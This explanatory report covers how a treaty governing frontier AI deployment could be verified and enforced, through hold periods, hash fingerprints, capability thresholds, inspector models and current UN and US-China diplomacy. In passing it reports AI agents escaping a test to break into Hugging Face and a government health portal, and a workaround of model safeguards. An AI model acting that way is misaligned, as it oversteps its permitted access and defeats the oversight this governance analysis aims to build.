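# How a treaty on AI deployment would be verified and enforced

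## What a deployment treaty would do, and what exists in December 2026

An AI deployment treaty would be an agreement between states on when the most capable AI systems may go into use and what must be in place first. No such treaty exists as of December 2026. No international agreement sets a date before which a state must hold a model back, and no international body has the right to enter a data centre and check. There are only a handful of proposals, some UN advisory bodies, a European-led convention on AI and human rights, and a recent and rather limited arrangement between the United States and China.

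The systems in question are frontier models, meaning AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. A frontier model will probably be ordinary within a year. Deployment means making a model available for real use, whether by the public, by a few selected customers, or inside the developer or a government.

Suppose the treaty has a hold period of ninety days between the day a state notifies the treaty body of a new model and the day anyone deploys it. Suppose it also has two safety conditions that must be met before deployment. Outside experts must have tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons, and the developer must have protected the model against theft. If a bank in another country started using the model on day twenty, that would be early deployment. It would also be early deployment if the developer waited the full ninety days but deployed the model without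 the tests. To deal with either case, the treaty body would need a way to learn what had happened, a procedure for deciding whether it was a breach, and some consequence for the state responsible.

A treaty that governs only deployment dates would not cover what AI systems do during testing. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) built by OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal. These incidents did much to push AI up the diplomatic agenda, but according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, they occurred during testing, before the systems reached customers.

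### Why the host state holds most of the control

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Running the model to produce answers or actions is called inference. For a frontier model, inference takes a lot of compute (processing power), most of it on specialised chips in data centres. Users don't need these chips themselves. When someone in Nairobi types a question, it travels to a data centre that may be on another continent, chips there run the model, and the answer comes back within seconds. A developer can serve customers in most of the world by loading copies of the weights in a few data centres, without ever sending customers the file.

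This gives governments very unequal power over a model. The state that hosts the developer can order the company to stop, search its offices and prosecute its managers. If the data centres are in a different state, that state can at least act against the buildings. A state that only has users can block the service on its own territory, but the model keeps running for everybody else.

A host government can restrict AI deployment without any other government's agreement, as the US did in June 2026. After a report that somebody had found a way round the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government directed the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update recounts. Nighat Dad, who has served on the UN's scientific panel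 on AI, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that only a few AI companies and the governments of the countries where they are based can slow AI down.

If a developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them, anyone with enough chips can run the model, and no government can recall the file. A deployment treaty therefore depends on the weights staying where the host state can reach them.

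### How a treaty binds a state

Treaties bind states, so a company like OpenAI cannot join one, and a treaty body would have no direct authority over it. Instead, each state would accept the obligation, turn it into domestic law, and punish any firm under its jurisdiction that disobeys. If a company deployed early, the treaty body would have to judge whether the state ordered the deployment, permitted it, or failed to prevent it. International law does not make a state responsible for everything that private firms do in its territory, so the drafters would have to spell out the duty, for instance by requiring each state to ensure that no developer under its jurisdiction deploys before the date.

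Some of the domestic law already exists. In November 2026, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University compared rules in the United States, the European Union and Saudi Arabia. According to Biometric Update's summary, Fusco found a voluntary federal process in the United States, under Executive Order 14409, and binding duties under California law and the EU's AI Act. A state with only a voluntary process would have to legislate before it could promise other states that its companies will wait.

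A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. First, a representative signs the text, which signals that the state intends to join. Then the state ratifies the treaty by completing the steps its constitution requires and formally declaring its consent to be bound. In the United States, the president needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate to ratify. A state becomes a party, fully bound by the treaty, only when it has ratified and the treaty has entered into force, which normally happens after a fixed number of ratifications. A signatory that has not ratified does not yet have to carry out the treaty's duties, but the law of treaties forbids it to defeat the treaty's purpose.

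A country can leave a treaty signed but unratified for decades. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has never ratified it. That treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States, so it has never entered into force. A reader who learned that forty countries had signed an AI treaty would still know little about which of them had to do anything.

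Treaties with demanding duties tend to have standing bodies as well. The Chemical Weapons Convention is typical. All its parties meet in a conference, which sets the budget and general policy and elects a smaller council of state representatives to handle suspected violations. A permanent secretariat receives the parties' reports and prepares decisions, and its technical inspectors visit sites and examine evidence. An AI treaty would probably have similar bodies, including a governing council that votes on whether a party has broken the rules, but people disagree about whether the inspectors should work for a new UN agency or for someone else.

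The inspectorate's work is verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is complying. Enforcement is whatever the council or other states do to end, punish or deter a breach. Proposals for AI often fail to separate the two, though either can exist without the other. A council might have excellent proof that a state deployed a model on day twenty and no means of making it stop. Powerful states might also be ready to impose heavy sanctions but never learn of the breach.

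### The September call and the UN

The nearest thing to a political demand for such a system is a joint appeal that President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched alongside the UN General Assembly on 21 September 2026. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders call on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to explore setting up an international institution that could write standards, "enable verification" and convene states once a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a measured level of ability at which duties begin to apply to the model.

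The third demand is the most important here, but it is cautiously worded. Its verb is "explore", and the institution would "enable" verification, which leaves open whether it would have its own inspectors. The demand doesn't mention penalties. The institution would convene states when a model crosses a threshold, but nothing in the demand requires the model to be held back until the meeting ends.

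The 22 leaders who signed the appeal come from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list published on 21 September has no one from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. The appeal stayed open for further endorsements, but in November Biometric Update still reported 22 signatories and noted that the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, had not signed. That is a serious gap, because a hold period agreed only among the signatories would bind hardly any of the companies whose models they are worried about.

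Five days after the launch, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed something closer to a treaty, a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention normally sets general duties and institutions first and leaves specific numbers to later agreements, as the 1992 climate convention did. Any deployment dates would come in those later agreements. Balakrishnan pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, as a model for technical standards, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a model for verification. The suggested starting point was more modest, consisting of scientific work on comparable tests and reporting of incidents across borders. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to open negotiations. Negotiations have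 not begun, but the Assembly has an informal meeting on responsible AI scheduled for 15 December.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI, neither of which has the power to inspect a company or a state, or to order anything. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others talk. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, and meets again in May 2027. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both bodies, as saying that the only point for reviewing them and perhaps giving them "more teeth" comes in 2027 or 2028. Oweke also pointed out that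 member states can bring a resolution to the General Assembly at any time. Agreement is a bigger obstacle than timing. At the July meetings, the article reports, the ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, described binding global frameworks as essentially out of reach in the present political climate.

The only binding treaty text on AI in general is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the UN and the EU, with more members than the EU. The signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the United States, but not China. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. Its parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the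 rule of law, and offer remedies to people harmed by those systems. A Conference of the Parties oversees it. The convention does not cover national security or defence, and it has no inspectorate. It also has no hold period, so a state could release a frontier model at any time and still comply fully.

### The United States and China

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council, the UN organ that can impose binding sanctions, held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that frontier models fall within the Council's remit because they spread dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security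 Council*, 2026). In November President Trump went further and said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In the same remarks he said that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", so his objection seems to be to who oversees AI.

China's stated position is close to the reverse. Its foreign ministry says the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, and its spokesperson repeated this in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) when a reporter asked whether talks with Washington would be enough. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat, to coordinate rules and widen access to AI, especially for developing countries. The proposal did not include inspectors. General support for the UN also commits China to little,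 and does not show that it would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre.

The two governments do talk to each other directly. Officials from both met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and a new dialogue opened in September 2026, the first under the two countries' mechanism for trade talks, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in the lead. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at their Washington summit to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue in November. (American statements call it a dialogue on "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI.)

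The US and China have not yet settled what the channel will carry. The investor Stephen Wu asked, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will be at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Triolo's example of a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. The release of a new model, even a very capable one, is not obviously an incident in this sense, and nothing public suggests that either side would have to announce a release.

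Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. An inspector would therefore have no standard for judging whether either country was complying.

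The November round of the dialogue was a separate event. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date both sides had confirmed, but it is uncertain whether officials met that day. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs as the main unfinished business, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

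People who follow the talks have low expectations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Yet the agenda has come close to the subject of a deployment treaty. Bessent said before Shenzhen that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion piece on what the dialogue should take up next, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Exchanging test methods does not commit anyone to wait for test results before releasing a model. An agreed duty to run the tests first would be a safety condition, if a loose one, and its wording would have to be precise enough for each government to tell whether the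 other had complied.

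## Writing deployment dates and safety conditions as rules that can be checked

A promise not to deploy "too soon" is easy to sign because nobody can show that a state has broken it. To make it checkable, drafters have to replace it with specific claims about files, dates and numbers, each of which could turn out to be false. The White House's agreement with American AI developers is similarly vague. It commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a comparison of American and Chinese oversight in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, it neither requires them to notify regulators nor sets deadlines for reporting. A company could therefore take a year to fix a serious flaw without telling anyone and still claim to have complied.

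Researchers have worked for a few years on turning policy goals into claims that can be checked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) looked at how countries could verify each other's claims about AI for three example policy goals. The newest attempt is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November and whose twelve authors include researchers from both countries. It examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses three complementary ways to verify a claim: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. For a hold period, oversight would probably come from people, such as evaluators who can read the developer's release records. Proof might be a cryptographic demonstration that a data centre is running one file and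 not another, and infrastructure might be devices in the data centre that record what the chips do. Shih, Song and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both governments will need more research and testing.

Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, gives examples of claims that could be checked in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. One is that the model running on a given set of chips is a specific model that has passed certain evaluations. A deployment treaty would need both this claim and dates.

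### The case of State A

Suppose State A, a party to the treaty, hosts a developer that has just finished a frontier model. State A notifies the treaty body on day 0. The treaty sets a 90-day hold period, so day 90 is the earliest lawful deployment date, and it allows up to 1,000 outside testers during the hold. On day 50, 40 days early, the developer opens the model to 20 million users. To show a breach, the inspectorate would need the treaty to settle the following points.

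| What the treaty must settle | In State A's case | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | The file whose fingerprint State A lodged on day 0 | Whether the chips serving the public run that file |
| Whether the treaty covers it | Its test scores exceed the capability threshold | The scores, by repeating the tests |
| When the clock started | Day 0 | The secretariat's dated receipt |
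| When the hold period ends | Day 90 | The date on which users first got access |
| Which safety conditions apply | Tests for help with biological weapons, and protection against theft | The evaluators' dated reports |
| How many people may use it | 1,000 testers until day 90 | Account records and the number of chips in use |

State A would have broken the treaty even if the model had passed every test by day 50.

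The fingerprint in the table is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single number in the weights gives a completely different one. Nobody can work back from the string to the weights, so a developer can submit it without revealing them. The final model's hash can be computed only once training is finished, so a state that must include it in the notice can't give notice of a half-trained model and let the 90 days run out while training continues.

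The fingerprint's precision also causes problems. Developers routinely round the numbers in a model to make it cheaper to run. The rounded model behaves much as before but has a new fingerprint, so the rule has to cover the notified file and anything derived from it. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the filters, instructions and tools around the model, so the notice would have to list those separately. Finally, nobody can read a fingerprint off a running machine just by looking at it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

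### Which models the treaty covers

Drafters could set the threshold by compute, money or capability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require rigorous oversight of development above a compute threshold, including audits of the models and of the developers' security and governance. A state can count compute before the model exists. But developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly capable models.

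The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would apply its strictest duties only to developers that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over three years, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. An auditor can easily check those figures, but a state laboratory with no revenue would be exempt from those duties however capable its model was.

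Capability is the measure closest to what governments worry about. IFP, another American think tank, favours "if-then" thresholds for automated AI research, which set a level of risk in advance and have consequences only if the research reaches it. It argues that such thresholds could help people with different forecasts to compromise. This seems right, because a government that doubts AI will ever reach the threshold gives up little by agreeing to it. But nobody knows a model's score until somebody has tested it, and a developer that would rather avoid the treaty has a reason to test badly. It is probably best to use compute to decide which models a state must get tested, and the test results to decide which of those it must hold back.

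### The clock and the conditions

A treaty could draw on a few timed rules for frontier AI, though none is international. An executive order that President Trump signed in 2026 asks developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

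Amodei's proposed wait would stop a developer from using a much more capable new model to help build the next frontier models, so that AI could not speed up its own improvement too quickly. It would not delay public release. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the period, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language account of the proposal, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version for itself in the meantime.

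The proposal specifies a number of days, which most do not, but an inspector would need much more, including a definition of "much more capable". Amodei wants an agency to set capability thresholds for blocking training or deployment, but suggests no values. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, raises two further problems with Anthropic's voluntary measures. Nobody outside the company can audit its dates, and the company itself decides what counts as exempt safety work and what falls under the work it has promised to delay. The first problem is fairly easy to fix, since a developer could file a fingerprint of the model with an outside body on the day training finishes. The second is much harder, because the same model on the same chips might switch between safety and capabilities research within a day, and the two could look identical from outside.

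A treaty also has to say when the waiting period starts. If sending the notice is enough, a state could start the period with a nearly empty form. It would be safer to start it when the secretariat confirms that the notice is complete, and to give the secretariat only a few days to do so. Without that deadline, the secretariat could delay a model's deployment by leaving the notice unread.

Safety conditions should also be written so that they can be checked. Lawyers could argue for years about what counts as "adequate protection against theft", but they would have much less to dispute if the condition were that a team approved by the treaty body had tried for 30 days to copy the model's weights and failed. Each condition should name the test and its version, who runs it, the pass mark, and when the results are due.

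Some safeguards are hard to write as rules that can be checked. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He says Anthropic has already written one document for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if inspectors can prove a model scores below the limit on a well-written test, somebody still has to show that staying below the limit reduces the danger, since a state could comply fully without making anyone safer.

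A treaty might allow 1,000 testers during the hold period, a million users from day 90 and everyone from day 120. But counting users can understate use, because one account may belong to a bank with millions of customers, and one customer may run thousands of AI agents. Drafters should therefore limit compute as well. Baker and colleagues call a deployment large-scale if it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. Applied literally, that definition could miss State A's 40 days, so the treaty should limit total computation, however long it takes. For example, 45,000 chips running for ten days do as much work as 5,000 running for ninety.

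### What counts as deployment

A treaty might usefully define a deployment event as occurring when anyone first uses the model for a purpose other than testing it, or gives people other than approved testers the means to use it. Some cases are hard to classify under this definition.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, has a narrower trigger. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new model available to a third party, while risks from internal use are handled separately through the company's own safety framework. Under a treaty with that trigger, State A's developer could use the model inside the company from day 1. There are good reasons to prohibit this. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased, and IFP warns that a widening gap between a company's internal and public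 models could concentrate power in the company. Prohibiting internal use would require more intrusive inspection, because checks on public products miss non-public deployments, as Baker and colleagues note. The developer also has to run the model to test it. A treaty could allow this on a declared group of chips for a listed set of purposes, but inspectors would again have the problem of telling one purpose from another.

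States will want to exempt their own use of AI, and the Council of Europe's AI convention already leaves out national security. With the same exemption in a deployment treaty, State A's army could use the model from day 1, and the developer might be tempted to describe any large government customer as a security customer. Refusing the exemption could keep the major powers out of the treaty. Drafters might instead require a notice and a fingerprint for military models too, but limit what inspectors may see of them.

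**A large "beta test".** State A would probably say that the release on day 50 was a beta test, meaning a trial of an unfinished product. That label means very little, since Google kept it on Gmail for five years, by which time the service had tens of millions of users. With a limit of 1,000 approved testers, inspectors can count the people using the system, whatever the developer calls the release. However, Baker and colleagues concede that frontier AI may be dangerous even without large-scale deployment, which is a reason to require the testers' names as well as their number.

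If every new fingerprint of an approved model started a new hold period, a developer that updates the model each month could never lawfully deploy an update. SB 53 requires a new report only when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version, but an inspector would need a numerical threshold to apply that phrase. The threshold could be the amount of extra training, but a developer can remove a model's safeguards with very little training. Repeating the main safety tests after each update would catch more. A new hold period could then begin only if the model had become markedly more capable or had failed a test it used to pass. The tests should also be repeated when the tools around the model change, since better tools can make it more capable without changing its fingerprint.

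**Releasing the weights.** China's binding rules on generative AI apply mainly to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing such a service. Under the definition above, publishing the weights is deployment because it gives everyone the means to use the model. Published weights should have a longer hold period than a hosted service, since no government can recall the file afterwards.

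**Deployment from another country.** State A's developer might load the weights in a data centre in State B and serve customers everywhere. The definition counts this as deployment wherever the chips are, but it does not settle who has broken the treaty. If responsibility depends on where the users are, as under the Chinese rules, it falls on states that can do little except block the service. If it depends only on where the chips are, developers will look for data centres in countries that never joined. The treaty could make State A responsible for its developer's conduct anywhere and for every transfer of the weights abroad. State B, if it is a party, would be responsible for what its data centres run. Because a company might still move its headquarters, State A's duty should stay with it, as the state that notified the model, until another party formally takes it over.

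### Changing the numbers without a new treaty

Many of these figures will be out of date soon after the treaty enters into force. Changing them in the main text would normally require an amendment that each state has to ratify. Treaties on technical subjects avoid this by putting such figures in annexes and giving the parties a quicker way to revise them.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has one of the strongest procedures for changing its limits. The secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes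 effect six months after the official notification. The original schedule would only have halved the use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, by the late 1990s. After adjustments in 1990 and 1992, the limit for developed countries was zero from the start of 1996.

The procedure covers only what the treaty already controls. To add a new group of chemicals, the parties have to amend the treaty, which is slower. In 1997 they did both at the same meeting. The adjustments took effect after six months without further action, while the amendment needed at least twenty ratifications. In an AI treaty, lengthening the hold period from 90 days to 120 would naturally be an adjustment, but extending the treaty from deployment to training would require an amendment.

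At the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, governments use tacit acceptance, which counts silence as consent. Under the 1974 convention on safety at sea, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A state that objects in time is not bound by the amendment, even if it takes effect for everyone else. The previous convention required two thirds of the parties to accept each amendment expressly, and several sets of amendments never reached that threshold.

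That right to opt out would be a problem for an AI treaty. If most frontier developers are in two countries, an objection from either one would exempt many of the relevant models from a stricter rule. The Montreal procedure closes this gap, but it is much harder for a government to accept, because it might ratify a 90-day hold and later be outvoted and bound to 180 days. A double majority could make that easier to accept if one of the two majorities had to come from the states that host frontier developers. Domestic law may also be an obstacle. In 2006 a US appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were not law that American courts could enforce. The United States might therefore need its own legislation to make each new annex bind its developers.

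The Montreal Protocol's procedure is also slow. It requires six months' notice before a decision and a six-month delay after it, and in that year a frontier model may become an ordinary one. The parties can shorten the delay in the decision itself, but not the notice period. An AI treaty would probably need to set both periods in weeks and have a standing group of experts review the thresholds on a fixed schedule. California requires an annual review of its definitions, but according to the National Law Review, the state's technology department can only recommend changes. The old definitions therefore stay in force until legislators act.

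## Who does the verifying

If State A's developer opens its model to 20 million users on day 50, an inspector has to confirm that the chips serving them are running the file that State A notified on day 0. The inspector could be an official of the treaty body, a private evaluator or an engineer sent by a rival government. The choice affects how much State A will let the inspector see and whether other governments will believe the report.

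### Who inspects under arms control treaties

In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden gathered about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students to work for two days on its database of arms control agreements. The database contains 99 verification mechanisms from treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. A single treaty may have several mechanisms, and the database records who inspects under each one.

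*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, distinguishes three inspector models. States can inspect each other (party-on-party inspection), create a new organisation to inspect them, or give the job to an existing one. In bilateral treaties, 95% of the mechanisms are party-on-party and 4.9% use institutional inspectors, meaning the staff of a new or existing organisation. In multilateral treaties, 47.4% of the mechanisms use institutional inspectors.

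*Who Watches?*, a companion analysis by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, gives some of the counts behind these figures. Of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, 58 are party-on-party. Of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, 53% are party-on-party, 26% use a body created by the treaty and 21% use an outside body. The first analysis counts 33 treaties and the second counts 31, and neither explains the difference. The percentages are unaffected because both use the same 99 mechanisms.

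The precedent for institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty is weaker than Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest. Only 18 of the 38 mechanisms in their data (47.4%) use such inspectors, and slightly more have states inspect each other. The data also show what governments agreed to, which may not be what worked. They prefer an institution partly because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, but a deployment treaty could have a hundred parties and still have most of its inspections in two countries. Their other reason, that a state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political, applies better to such a treaty.

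Institutional bodies carry out a disproportionate share of challenge verifications, which follow an accusation of cheating. Chennery and colleagues found that these bodies conducted 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the database, although they account for only 21% of all mechanisms. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because an accused government will probably find it easier to let in an international official than an inspector from the country accusing it.

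Treaty parties can inspect each other thoroughly. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

### The candidates

An AI treaty has more options than these three models, because governments and private firms already test frontier AI systems. The table gives a rough judgement of each option.

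| Candidate | Independence | Expertise | Access | Speed | Acceptability to rival powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretariat | Fair, but member states control the budget | Very little on frontier models | None today | A small unit could start within months | China favours the UN; the US does not |
| New treaty agency | High, if the treaty protects staff and budget | It would have to hire it | Whatever the treaty grants | Slow to set up | Depends on who sits on its council |
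| Existing agency | As good as the agency's own | Inspection skills, little AI | Needs a new mandate | Faster than a new agency | Old disputes come with it |
| National AI institutes | Low, since each serves a government | The best in the public sector | Voluntary, through agreements with developers | Already testing | Low outside their own alliances |
| Accredited private evaluators | Doubtful if the developer pays | High | By contract | Fast | Depends on who accredits them |
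| The parties themselves | None | High in a few states | Potentially the deepest | Fast once agreed | Good between equals, poor for everyone else |

The UN Secretariat would have to build its capacity for verification almost from nothing. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, writes in an article for PassBlue that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Accascina suggests a small evaluation unit built from assets the UN already owns, such as its International Computing Center. Developers would extend their existing voluntary testing agreements with the British and American governments to this unit. This might give the other 191 member states some assurance about new models. But a developer can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, and has most reason to do so when the unit is about to report an early deployment.

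Giving the work to an existing agency can save years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, could rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had existed since 1957. In a September appeal published by the President of the Republic of Finland, 22 leaders likewise ask states to "build on existing international mechanisms". Andersson Sundén and colleagues oppose giving the IAEA extra duties on AI. They point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so AI inspectors have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. That objection applies more to safety conditions than to dates. To check a date, inspectors would establish whether a particular file was serving the public on day 50, which is a question of fact much like those nuclear inspectors deal with.

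Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation probably know more about testing frontier models than any other public bodies. But each answers to a government with companies or allies to protect, and the international network of such institutes began in November 2024 without China. Even a direct arrangement between the United States and China would have no obvious pair of agencies to run it. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institutional structure that combines skill in evaluating models with national-security authority and access to top leaders.

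Private evaluators can hire quickly and pay well, but they usually depend on the companies they assess. Shipping has long had this problem, because governments let private classification societies survey ships at the owners' expense. One such society, the American Bureau of Shipping, surveyed the tanker Prestige about six months before it broke up off Spain in 2002. A treaty body could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the evaluator itself and paying it from a common fund.

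### Certifying governments instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave national regulators to oversee companies. States would agree on minimum standards, and each would then put them into domestic law and appoint a regulator to enforce them. In the version the paper sketches, the regulator would license frontier models above a compute threshold, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed firm, and would have to account for every specialised chip it bought.

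The organisation would audit the state to check whether it had adopted the standards and could reliably enforce them. Certified states would keep full access to each other's markets for AI products and chips, while uncertified states would lose some of that access.

Aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each government oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country does not meet international standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, also assesses whether a country's rules achieve 11 defined outcomes. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Money laundering may not have fallen by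 nearly as much, since a country can comply on paper long before its banks change their practices.

The main reason for keeping international staff out of the companies is secrecy. An inspector who knows enough to judge a frontier model's safety will probably also learn how the developer built it. Trager and colleagues think secrets would be likely to leak if an international organisation scrutinised the most advanced firms, so they want the national regulator to act as a "firewall". States that can't afford a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their firms, which might also make their compliance more believable. They recall that Hans Blix, as head of the IAEA, compared its work to lift inspection, where people would trust a certificate less if it came from the building's owner.

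Under this design, State A's own regulator, not the international organisation, should catch State A's release on day 50. The organisation would later ask whether it had. This would work reasonably well if State A were merely careless, but badly if it wanted the early deployment, because the regulator would be working for the government that had broken the treaty. This conflict of interest is less likely in aviation, since few governments want unsafe airlines, while many might like their AI company to be first. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so a treaty covering such systems would need other inspectors.

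Certification therefore seems better suited to the many states that only host data centres or users. The treaty would also need some direct checking for the few states with frontier developers.

### An agency with its own inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban training above a set amount of compute. This ban goes far beyond a hold period, but the draft describes an agency in enough detail that a deployment treaty could borrow from it.

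The agency would have the same three organs as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its conference would meet at least once a year, with one vote for each party. Its Executive Council would have 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) would always have seats, and the conference would elect the other ten for two-year terms, with a fair spread across regions. The Technical Secretariat would have divisions for tracking chips, checking how they are used and consolidating information, among others.

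The council would appoint the secretariat's director-general by a two-thirds majority to a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall the director-general by the same majority. Short-notice inspections would need only a simple majority, and no country would have a veto. The council could therefore send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre even if the host government objected.

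The director-general could also change certain technical thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council would have 24 hours to seek consensus before a majority vote. This is much faster than the Montreal Protocol's six months' notice, though it gives one official a great deal of power.

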